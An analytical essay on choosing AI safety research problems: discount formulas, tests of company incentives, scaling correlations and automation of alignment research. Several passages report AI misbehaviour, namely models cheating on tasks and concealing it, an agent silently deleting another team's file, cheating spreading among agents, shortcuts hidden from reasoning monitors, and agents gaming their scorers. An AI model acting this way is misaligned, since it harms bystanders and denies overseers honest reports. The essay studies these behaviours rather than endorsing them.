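Let V be the value of having a solution before the deadline, p the chance that others find one by then, and q the chance that a new project does. If the two outcomes are independent, both fail with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The project therefore raises the chance of a solution from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference is q(1 − p), so the project is worth

Vq(1 − p)

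Suppose q is 5%. If others have a 90% chance of success, the project is worth 0.5% of V. If they have a 20% chance, it is worth 4% of V, or eight times as much. Problem A looked eight times as good a choice as problem B, but that advantage disappears if companies have a 90% chance of solving A and a 20% chance of solving B, and the headcounts did not count the companies' future work.

Errors in p matter most when p is high. Raising p from 90% to 95% halves the project's value, while raising it from 20% to 25% lowers the value by only a sixteenth.

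The formula gives no credit to a project that succeeds when the companies also succeed, but such a project may still help by finishing first. Let e be the average gain from an earlier solution in those cases, as a share of V, counting zero when a company gets there first. The project is then worth

Vq(1 − p + pe)

If e is 10%, a project on the problem that companies will probably solve is worth 0.95% of V instead of 0.5%, while the value of the other project rises only from 4% to 4.1%. Having a solution early adds a lot of value when other safety research needs it as a starting point, but little when it would sit unused until dangerous models arrive.

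A project's success is rarely independent of the companies' success, because a problem that is easy for companies is usually easier for everyone. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Companies have a 90% chance of solving it if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard, and the project's chances are 9% and 1%. The companies' average chance, p, is then 50% and the project's, q, is 5%, so the basic formula gives 2.5% of V. The true figure is 0.9%, because the project mostly succeeds when the companies do too. A project that uses a method companies have ignored might do better than the formula's estimate. If it succeeded only where they failed, it would be worth 5% of V.

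### Counting company work once

If the analyst measures neglectedness by counting effort up to the time the project pays off, the estimate already includes future company work. Applying the discount as well would count that work twice.

In the earlier log-uniform example, the rest of the world put 3,000 researcher-years into a problem by the deadline, and a programme that added 500 more had a 2.2% chance of being decisive. That 2.2% is the chance that the others fall short and the programme makes up the difference, so multiplying it by the 51% chance that the others fail would count their failure twice and wrongly reduce the figure to 1.1%. The error grows with p, the others' chance of success. If they supply 50,000 researcher-years, p is about 90%, and the same mistake makes the programme's chance of being decisive look about ten times smaller than it is.

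An analyst should therefore either include company effort in neglectedness or count only outside researchers and apply the discount. Including company effort suits problems where companies publish their results, because everyone's work then adds up, while the discount suits problems that companies work on privately.

Estimates of importance can contain the same mistake. Someone who bases the estimate on an ordinary forecast of the failure, instead of the probability of failure if nobody solves the problem, has already assumed that companies will solve part of the problem.

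### Four tests for whether a company will solve it

Companies seldom say which problems they expect to solve, so an analyst has to judge p largely from their incentives. The analyst can ask whether the failure costs the developer revenue, whether customers can see it, whether outsiders bear the harm, and whether it appears before it becomes dangerous.

Revenue is the most obvious incentive for companies to solve alignment problems. Delaney, Guest and Williams give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose alter ego "Sydney" threatened users and damaged the company's reputation (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024). But revenue can also discourage a fix. An AI that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue goals persistently. These tendencies make power-seeking a concern, but suppressing them could make the product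 less useful.

Customers can only complain about failures they notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of AI agents misbehaving. About 43% concern overeager agents and 17% destructive actions, while only 1.2% concern tampering with tests and 0.4% hidden backdoors. Hidden failures may be rare, or users may seldom find them, and we can't tell which from complaints. Asking the model isn't a reliable check. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

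A paying customer may not mind a failure that hurts somebody else. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Law and bad publicity can make the developer bear the consequences of such failures, but they work poorly when nobody can tell whose system was at fault. Delaney and colleagues expect this difficulty to weaken companies' incentives to study harms that arise when several AI systems interact.

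Companies are good at fixing failures they can observe repeatedly, so it matters how early a failure appears. They have years of trial and error to fix one that appears in weak models, but they may get no second attempt if it first appears in a model that can do serious damage.

The table applies the tests to four failures. The answers are rough judgements.

| Failure | Costs revenue | Customers see it | Outsiders bear the harm | Appears before it is dangerous |
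|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot ignores instructions | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Coding agent fakes a result | If found | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Model helps a user plan an attack | Through scandal or law | No | Yes | Partly |
| Model hides its aims | Only once it acts on them | No | Yes | Unclear |

An analyst might give companies a 95% chance of fixing failures to follow instructions in time, and a 20% chance of fixing hidden aims in time. If the two problems were equally important and projects on them equally likely to succeed, a project on hidden aims would be worth sixteen times as much as one on following instructions, because the chance that companies leave the problem unsolved is 80% rather than 5%. Cheap research by AI systems would raise companies' chances of fixing both problems, though perhaps not equally.

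### What companies publish

To see which safety problems companies work on, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted best. They then predicted how company effort in each category would change, based on whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product would give companies a reason to do the work.

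| Research area | Papers | Prediction for company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | Some increase |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little change |
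| Model organisms | 1 | Little change |
| Control | 0 | Some increase |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little change |

The four largest areas account for 86% of the papers. Safety by design, the search for alternatives to today's deep learning that are easier to prove safe, takes too long to benefit most companies. Model organisms are simple models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. Building one can bring bad press, and a company that has documented a danger may be easier to sue for ignoring it.

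Paper counts are an imperfect guide to p, partly because they measure effort rather than success. Companies may also keep results secret to protect a commercial lead, especially on robustness, where publishing a defence can help attackers. The search missed relevant work by DeepMind on how AI agents cooperate. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect the company's history and values more than any incentive its competitors share.

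Outside work on safety evaluations can be valuable even when p is high. Companies will certainly produce some tests, because they want to show regulators and customers that their models are safe. But they also have a reason to make the tests easy to pass, so the relevant p is the chance that they produce a rigorous test, which is lower.

Some of the predictions have come true. Control had no papers in the 2024 count, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on control, cheating, and models that deliberately underperform in tests. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to take up control if outsiders first showed it was promising. If that is what happened, the discount formula undervalues the outsiders' early work, because it treats p as fixed when that work raised p.

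Anthropic has also continued research close to model organisms, as Delaney and colleagues thought it might. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions a study Anthropic released in August, in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

A company's public plans are a poor measure of how much research it does. Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) pointed out in November that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. Anthropic does alignment research, so an analyst who relied on the roadmap would set p too low.

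### The case of human feedback

In hindsight, the discount would have applied to RLHF, or training on human feedback. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. The problem it addresses passes every test for a high p, because a model that misreads requests loses customers, users notice the failure at once and bear most of the harm, and the failure appears in weak models.

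Christiano made a similar point in his 2023 review of the research. As models improved, RLHF became more important commercially, but it also became more certain that somebody would have developed it anyway. If that was almost certain, nearly all the value of the early safety work came from having the method sooner. Christiano mainly defends that work by arguing that researchers needed a basic version before they could study how it fails, which amounts to claiming that having it sooner was a large benefit. Critics who blame RLHF for speeding up the AI industry are in effect saying that having it sooner did more harm than good.

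Not every problem in human feedback had the same p, though. People can't reliably rate answers they don't understand, so RLHF becomes less dependable as models become more capable than the people rating them. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were ready to use over speculative ones like this. A researcher who avoided all work on human feedback because companies were already doing some of it would have missed the part that companies had least reason to do.

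### What improves with scale

Companies may also solve a safety problem without trying, if it goes away as models become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a paper led by Richard Ren, offers a way to look for such problems. It used the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, it gave each model a single capabilities score, using the weighted combination of tests that best captured the differences between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation in the test scores. The paper then measured how closely the ranking of models by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

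The results below count a higher benchmark score as safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Questions used in research on overseeing advanced models | 78% and 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer | 62% and 79% |
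| Older adversarial text | 46% to 82% |
| Bias | −37% to 33% |
| Calibration error | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat safeguards) | −43% to −28% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −53% to −46% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% to −81% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team regarded anything below 40% as low.

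They advise working on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow. If a benchmark measures a safety property well and its scores correlate closely with capabilities, larger models will probably have more of that property even if current ones lack it. In the discount, p is high because companies will build larger models anyway. The same applies to a new technique that makes a safety property improve with scale. Once developers adopt it widely, researchers can move on.

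The condition that the benchmark measures the property well is hard to meet. A high correlation may mean that scale is solving the problem, or that the benchmark is another test of general ability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment failures people worry about most may persist in capable models without showing up in current alignment benchmarks. Inferring a high p from a high correlation would then lead researchers away from an unsolved problem.

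The result can also depend on the choice of metric. Calibration error had a correlation of 20%, but the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% because it also rewards accuracy. The calibration problem therefore looks likely to solve itself when measured by the Brier score, but not when measured by calibration error.

A rank correlation measures how consistently scores rise with capability, but not how much they rise. If every more capable model scored slightly higher than the last, the correlation would be 100% even if the best model still failed half the time. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope. The sample is also small, at 26 models, so a measured correlation of 20% is compatible with a true one from about −20% to 55%. Several models came from the same families, which widens that range. The models are now more than two years old.

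A test of a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, supports the warning that scale doesn't reliably improve behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted attacks on outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

A low or negative correlation doesn't by itself make p low. It means that scale alone won't fix the problem, but a company may still pay to fix it. For example, a company has reason to fix a model that merely agrees with the user, because customers can notice the flaw and it makes the product less useful. The correlation and the four tests measure different things, and the best candidates for outside work are problems that neither scale nor commercial pressure will solve.

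### Fixing the symptom

A company under pressure to remove a failure may remove only the visible part. Google's report, as quoted by Cheng, describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

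If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, silent ones became about four times as common. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Google's researchers also looked at a comparable run in which they hid the reasoning from the training process. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

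Google found and published this problem itself, so the case also shows a company catching a false fix. But it is still a reason to split p into two parts: the chance that companies fix a failure well enough that customers stop complaining, and the chance that such a fix also removes the cause. If these are 90% and 40%, companies have a 36% chance of solving the problem. A project with a 5% chance of success is then worth 3.2% of V, over six times the 0.5% we would get by treating every fix as a solution. The project may also need different aims, because once the visible failures are gone, the remaining ones are harder to study.

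### Uneven pressure

Commercial pressure doesn't affect every developer equally. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

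| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. All these developers compete for similar users, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. Part of the gap within Google may reflect progress, since Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation. The results fit the view that companies can greatly reduce a failure once it threatens their business, but also show that some companies release models without doing so.

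The value of outside research on these problems depends on which developers can cause the harm. If only the leading company can, what matters is the chance that it solves the problem. If any one of five companies could cause the catastrophe, all five have to solve it. If each has an independent 90% chance, the chance that all succeed is only 59%. A public method from an outside researcher could then be worth more than the leader's record suggests, especially if the leader keeps its own method secret. The public method would still have to be cheap enough for the slowest company to adopt.

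Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that such cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. But a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may be weak evidence that a model is safe in other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too.

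Rejecting a cheat didn't undo its effect, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. On a fresh problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

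Delaney and colleagues expected company effort to change little in some areas, including multi-agent safety. Customers who use large teams of agents may now give companies some of the incentive they lacked. Until there is evidence of this, the low rates for single agents are a reason to raise p for cheating by one agent, but hardly at all for cheating that spreads through a group.

### Legible and illegible problems

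The tests so far concern what customers can see. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai instead classifies problems by how well decision-makers can understand them. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. It is illegible if it is so obscure or hard to understand that they may well allow deployment anyway. Dai treats legibility as a spectrum and uses two categories for simplicity.

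Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. The value is low because leaders who won't deploy without a solution will pay for one. It can be negative because solving these problems leads to earlier deployment. A project can change from good to bad partway through if it makes its own problem legible while others stay obscure.

*Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai's list of candidates, includes the worry that AI systems may be too poor at philosophy to help with safety research, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. Dai had left such examples out of the original argument because readers tend to dismiss an illegible problem as not a real problem. The category is hard to use because an illegible problem and an unimportant one can look the same to almost everyone. A researcher who claims to have found an illegible problem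 therefore needs some other way to show that it is important.

One commenter replied that leaders might tolerate far more risk than Dai assumes, and that competition might lead them to deploy even if researchers clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another recalled that people had once confidently predicted that nobody would connect a powerful AI to the internet. If these commenters are right, solving a legible problem does less harm than Dai fears. Companies would also be less likely to solve the problem before deploying, so p would be lower and the work would be worth more.

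Another reply is that problems usually become legible gradually. Working on a half-understood problem can produce demonstrations that help leaders understand the rest of it. A commenter on Dai's list applied the distinction between legible and illegible problems to jobs, arguing that alignment work inside AI companies is almost by definition on legible problems. The commenter made exceptions for people who can explain why their own work is not on legible problems, or who are trying to make obscure problems clear to colleagues.

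The discount formula helps compare solving an illegible problem with explaining it. Let V be the value of a solution that every developer uses. Suppose companies have a 10% chance of solving the problem now, and would have a 60% chance if their leaders understood it. A researcher with a 5% chance of making them understand adds 2.5% of V in expectation. If the same researcher has a 5% chance of solving the problem alone, working on a solution adds 4.5% of V, provided every developer would adopt it. But leaders who don't recognise a problem have little reason to adopt a solution to it. If only one in five would, working on a solution adds 0.9% of V, and explaining the problem is the better project.

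## Problems that can be left to automated research

Today's headcounts also leave out future effort from AI systems. These systems already do part of the research, and if they come to do most of it, a problem with 50 researchers today could receive thousands of researcher-years before its deadline.

Under logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year adds a/W to expected progress, where a is tractability and W is all the effort that people and AI systems will have put in by the deadline. If people alone would supply 1,000 researcher-years and AI systems raise the total to 50,000, a researcher-year of work today adds one-fiftieth as much as it would have without them. In the earlier log-uniform example, it adds 0.0003 percentage points to the chance of a solution instead of 0.014, because the chance that somebody solves the problem anyway has risen from 33% to 90%. W already includes the AI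 labour, so applying the counterfactual discount for it as well would count it twice.

If AI labour multiplied the effort on every problem by 50, the ranking of problems wouldn't change. If problem A had looked eight times as good a choice as problem B, it would still look eight times as good. But if AI labour multiplied only the effort on B by 50, A would look 400 times as good. Someone choosing between research questions therefore needs to know which of them AI systems will work on and how useful that work will be.

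### Work that keeps its value

The factor of 50 rests on the assumption that a researcher-year today is interchangeable with one that an AI system supplies later. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined when this assumption fails, in an essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk. One effect, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours waiting, because people who work on a distant danger may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

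That tenth shouldn't simply be multiplied by the fiftieth, because the larger W already covers one of Ord's reasons, that others might have done the work anyway. Ord also expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, writing when surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI. It is easier to see which problems matter when the danger is a few years away.

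Work that steers or speeds up later work is worth more when it comes early. Ord's examples include working out which direction a field should take, training people, and recruiting more of them. Ord guessed that such work could be worth ten times as much now as later. The logarithmic formula gives a reason. If a better research tool makes all later work 1% more productive, it adds about 0.01a to expected progress, however much work is done in total. That equals 10 researcher-years of direct work when the total is 1,000, and 500 when AI labour has raised the total to 50,000, because each researcher-year of direct work then adds much less.

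Some work has to happen in sequence. If a question needs three six-month studies, each depending on the last, AI labour that arrives a year before the deadline can't finish all three unless it also shortens them, so somebody has to run the first study now. Ord was least certain about this effect, and the examples Ord knew from business spanned a couple of years at most.

Limited computing power can also hold research back when labour is plentiful. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of labour if computing power stays fixed. Fifty times the labour then produces about seven times the research, and the relative value of work done today falls by a factor of about seven instead of 50. For a question that needs only thought, it still falls by the full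 factor of 50, provided that AI systems can do the thinking.

AI labour is also useless if nobody can trust it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI systems doing the research will be honest enough to rely on, and that otherwise the total stays at 1,000 researcher-years. A project that raises this chance by one percentage point is then worth about as much as 77 researcher-years of direct work on the problem. It would be worth more if the same systems also worked on other problems.

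Even honest AI researchers may produce answers that people can't check. If people could recognise and use only 2% of the AI work on some question, the 49,000 extra researcher-years would count as 980. The value of working on that question today would then be halved.

Finally, the danger may arrive before automated research does. In a postscript crediting Cotton-Barratt, Ord argues that if the danger arrives early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each unit of work matters more. The table assumes a total of 1,000 researcher-years if the danger arrives first and 50,000 if it doesn't.

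| Chance the deadline comes first | Factor lost by work today | Share of its value from the early case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0% |
| 1% | 34 | 34% |
| 5% | 14 | 72% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 93% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 98% |

With a 5% chance of an early deadline, work today is worth about 3.4 times as much as it would be without one, though its value still falls by a factor of 14. An analyst who averaged the two totals and divided by the result would miss this increase, because the case where extra work matters least dominates the average. The table also implies that people working directly on a problem today should choose projects that would be useful if the deadline came early. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world should shape the field's whole portfolio of work.

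### How fast AI labour is growing

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure, an index of benchmark scores, has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

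METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

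A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in labour. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Squaring that to allow for the computing power that experiments need gives four to nine times the labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

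Even if 100 people working on an alignment problem each got ten times as much done, they would supply only 1,000 researcher-years a year and need about 50 years to reach a total of 50,000. Reaching that total in a few years would require the increase to keep growing, or companies to assign far more AI labour to the problem than those 100 people direct.

The same acceleration can bring the deadline forward. At the old pace, 100 people with five years left would supply 500 researcher-years. If they become ten times as productive but have only one year left, they supply the equivalent of 1,000, so a unit of work today loses only half its value. Cotra's naive extrapolation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year, so such a short deadline is plausible. Recent forecasts have also been too slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the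 AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### AI systems at work on alignment

METR's estimate concerns research on making models more capable. For alignment research, the clearest evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability that it recovers. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the strong model reaches its full ability.

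Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing a forum and a server that scored their attempts, reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. That is about seven times as many hours as the two people worked, assuming eight-hour days, but at $22 an hour the number of agent hours was hardly a constraint.

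The experiment used two small open models, with 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, and its success didn't carry over to a larger system. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that on Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, the agents' method gained 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The agents may have found something that works only on small models, as human researchers also do. They also gamed the scoring in ways that Anthropic hadn't anticipated, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to leave alignment research to them.

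Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical for problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations. An evaluation has to give agents a score they can improve without overfitting to it. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. Better scores are useful, but given the history of adversarial robustness, the failures themselves may not have become equally rare.

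If AI labour goes mainly to questions with a good metric for progress, each new metric moves a question from those people should work on to those they can leave to AI. Designing such metrics is then one of the best uses of a researcher's time, as long as they measure what matters. With a misleading metric, thousands of researcher-years would go toward the wrong goal.

### From well-specified tasks to open questions

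Most of the impressive results come from tasks with a clear measure of success. In a small trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster using one of two models, and their success was measured by the script's running time. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

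There is no such measure for choosing what to study. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update of its capability tests, added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic identified the first of these skills, evaluation design, as the new bottleneck.

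The weakness may not last. A year ago METR placed models clearly below its bar for evaluation design, and Opus 5.5 is now borderline above it. Part of the difficulty is that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is hard when it takes months to learn whether a research direction is good.

Companies' internal data show a similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from two months later. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that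 runs models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, the task length extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured. People disagree about how to interpret such gaps, and real work may be harder partly because it depends on context that the agent lacks.

How much AI speeds up work on an alignment question depends on how much of that work is hard to automate. If AI makes the well-specified part of a project ten times faster but doesn't speed up the part that requires judgement, a project that is one tenth judgement finishes about five times faster, and one that is half judgement only 1.8 times faster. An analyst who applied the tenfold figure to both projects would overestimate the AI labour going into the second by a factor of more than five.

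### The dispute over deferral

Those who would defer most technical questions think people should focus on building trustworthy AI researchers and leave the rest to them. OpenAI comes close to this in its plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it points out can also work on alignment. Anthropic suggests that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would get around the problem of grading, because people could use answers they can check to train models on questions whose answers they can't. If that works, human effort on almost any other technical question will seem relatively unimportant in hindsight.

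The opposing argument is that nobody can tell a good answer to the hardest questions from a persuasive one. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* applies this argument to the dangers that would remain even if AI systems did what people intend, such as acting on a mistaken moral theory. Experts can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but they may not be able to say whether he was better than Hume. These problems need better work than either produced, and developers can't steer training towards work that experts can't reliably judge. The essay also predicts that AI will become good at AI research before philosophy, so models could move beyond human control before anyone has the answers. Even a system that worked out the right answer might not act on it.

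Alignment has questions of this kind too, such as what it means for a model to share someone's aims. METR's results on philosophical arguments are some evidence for the worry. But the argument doesn't show that people should work on these questions now, because a question that AI can't answer may be just as intractable for people. The same essay says that comparable philosophical problems have seen depressingly little progress in 300 years and predicts no meaningful progress on them in the next ten, so it favors pausing AI development over direct research.

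One commenter on the essay replied that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the remaining problems itself. The difficulty is then judging whether its values are adequate, which somebody has to do before handing over the work. For now, even OpenAI leaves it to people to set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Leaving a research task to AI agents seems easy to justify when a trustworthy score can measure their progress, and hard to justify when the task is to decide whether a score is trustworthy. Many research problems include both kinds of task. In deception detection, for example, AI agents could search for a detector that performs better on a fixed collection of deceptive models. People have more reason to build that collection themselves, and to do it early, because the agents that would otherwise build it are among the systems the detector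 has to test.

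## Thresholds and increasing returns

A collection of deceptive models for testing detectors might be of little use until it contained dozens of models trained in different ways, because a detector that passed on the first two or three might have learned only their quirks. Logarithmic returns are a poor model for work that is known to require a large investment before it produces much benefit. Such work may need a minimum team size or an expensive training run, or it may produce a standard that protects nobody until most developers adopt it.

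In the COVID-19 example, a second million dollars would not have delivered a vaccine, but a second hundred billion might have. The commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* who gave this example also considered a defence of the logarithmic curve. Early work can attract later spending, so the second million might deserve credit for some of the billions that follow. The defence fails here because far more than $2 million was obviously going to be spent whatever the first researchers did.

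### The S-shaped curve

In *Concave and convex altruism*, Moorhouse (2022) calls the curve that relates effort to good done an "impact function". The curve is concave where each extra unit of effort adds less than the last, and convex where each adds more. A logarithmic curve is concave everywhere. Probably no real curve is convex forever, but many are S-shaped, convex at first and concave later. Moorhouse's example is a gold deposit deep underground. The first efforts go into digging down to it, the next bring up the gold easiest to reach, and the rest is harder and harder to extract.

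Suppose problem C is as important as problem A, so that solving it would cut extinction risk by 2 percentage points, and five people work on it. The share of C that W researchers solve is

W³ ÷ (W³ + 100³)

| Researchers on C | Share solved | Share added by the next researcher | Average share per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.0025% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 0.19% | 0.06% |
| 50 | 11% | 0.60% | 0.22% |
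| 80 | 34% | 0.84% | 0.42% |
| 125 | 66% | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| 200 | 89% | 0.15% | 0.44% |
| 400 | 98% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Each newcomer adds more than the last until about 80 people work on C. The average contribution per person keeps rising until about 126 people, because each newcomer still adds more than the average. The next table compares C with the two earlier problems, which have logarithmic returns and already have 50 and 500 people working on them.

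| Extinction risk removed (percentage points) | One newcomer | 120 newcomers | Average of the 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.0057 | 0.35 | 0.0029 |
| Problem B | 0.0007 | 0.08 | 0.0006 |
| Problem C | 0.0002 | 1.32 | 0.0110 |

C is the worst choice for one newcomer but the best for a group of 120, who would do nearly four times as much good on C as on A. The ITN product measures marginal value at today's effort, so it ranks C last. That ranking is correct for a person acting alone, but a large funder who relied on it would reject the best option.

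No single tractability score can describe C, because doubling from 5 researchers to 10 solves 0.09% of the problem, while doubling from 50 to 100 solves 39%. An analyst who noticed how few people work on C and assumed it was as tractable as A would overestimate the next newcomer's contribution by a factor of almost 300. A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of the size the analyst plans to make, rather than for one extra person or dollar. The analyst then has to measure tractability over the same increase in effort.

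### A worked example with a fixed cost

Suppose researchers can study a safety method only on a large model built for the purpose, and training that model costs $30 million. They can then run up to ten studies, each of which costs $2 million and solves 5% of the problem.

| Budget | Share solved | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 0% | – |
| $32 million | 5% | $6.4 million |
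| $40 million | 25% | $1.6 million |
| $50 million | 50% | $1 million |

Apart from training, the tenth study costs as much as the first and achieves as much. The average cost per study falls because the cost of training is spread over more studies. Moorhouse compares this to hiring a photographer, who has to travel and set up the equipment even to take one picture.

Now suppose a second problem is equally important, and every $1.5 million spent on it solves 1% of it. A funder with $20 million can solve 13% of the second problem and none of the first. A funder with $50 million can solve 33% of the second or 50% of the first. The training run becomes the better choice at $42 million, which pays for six studies.

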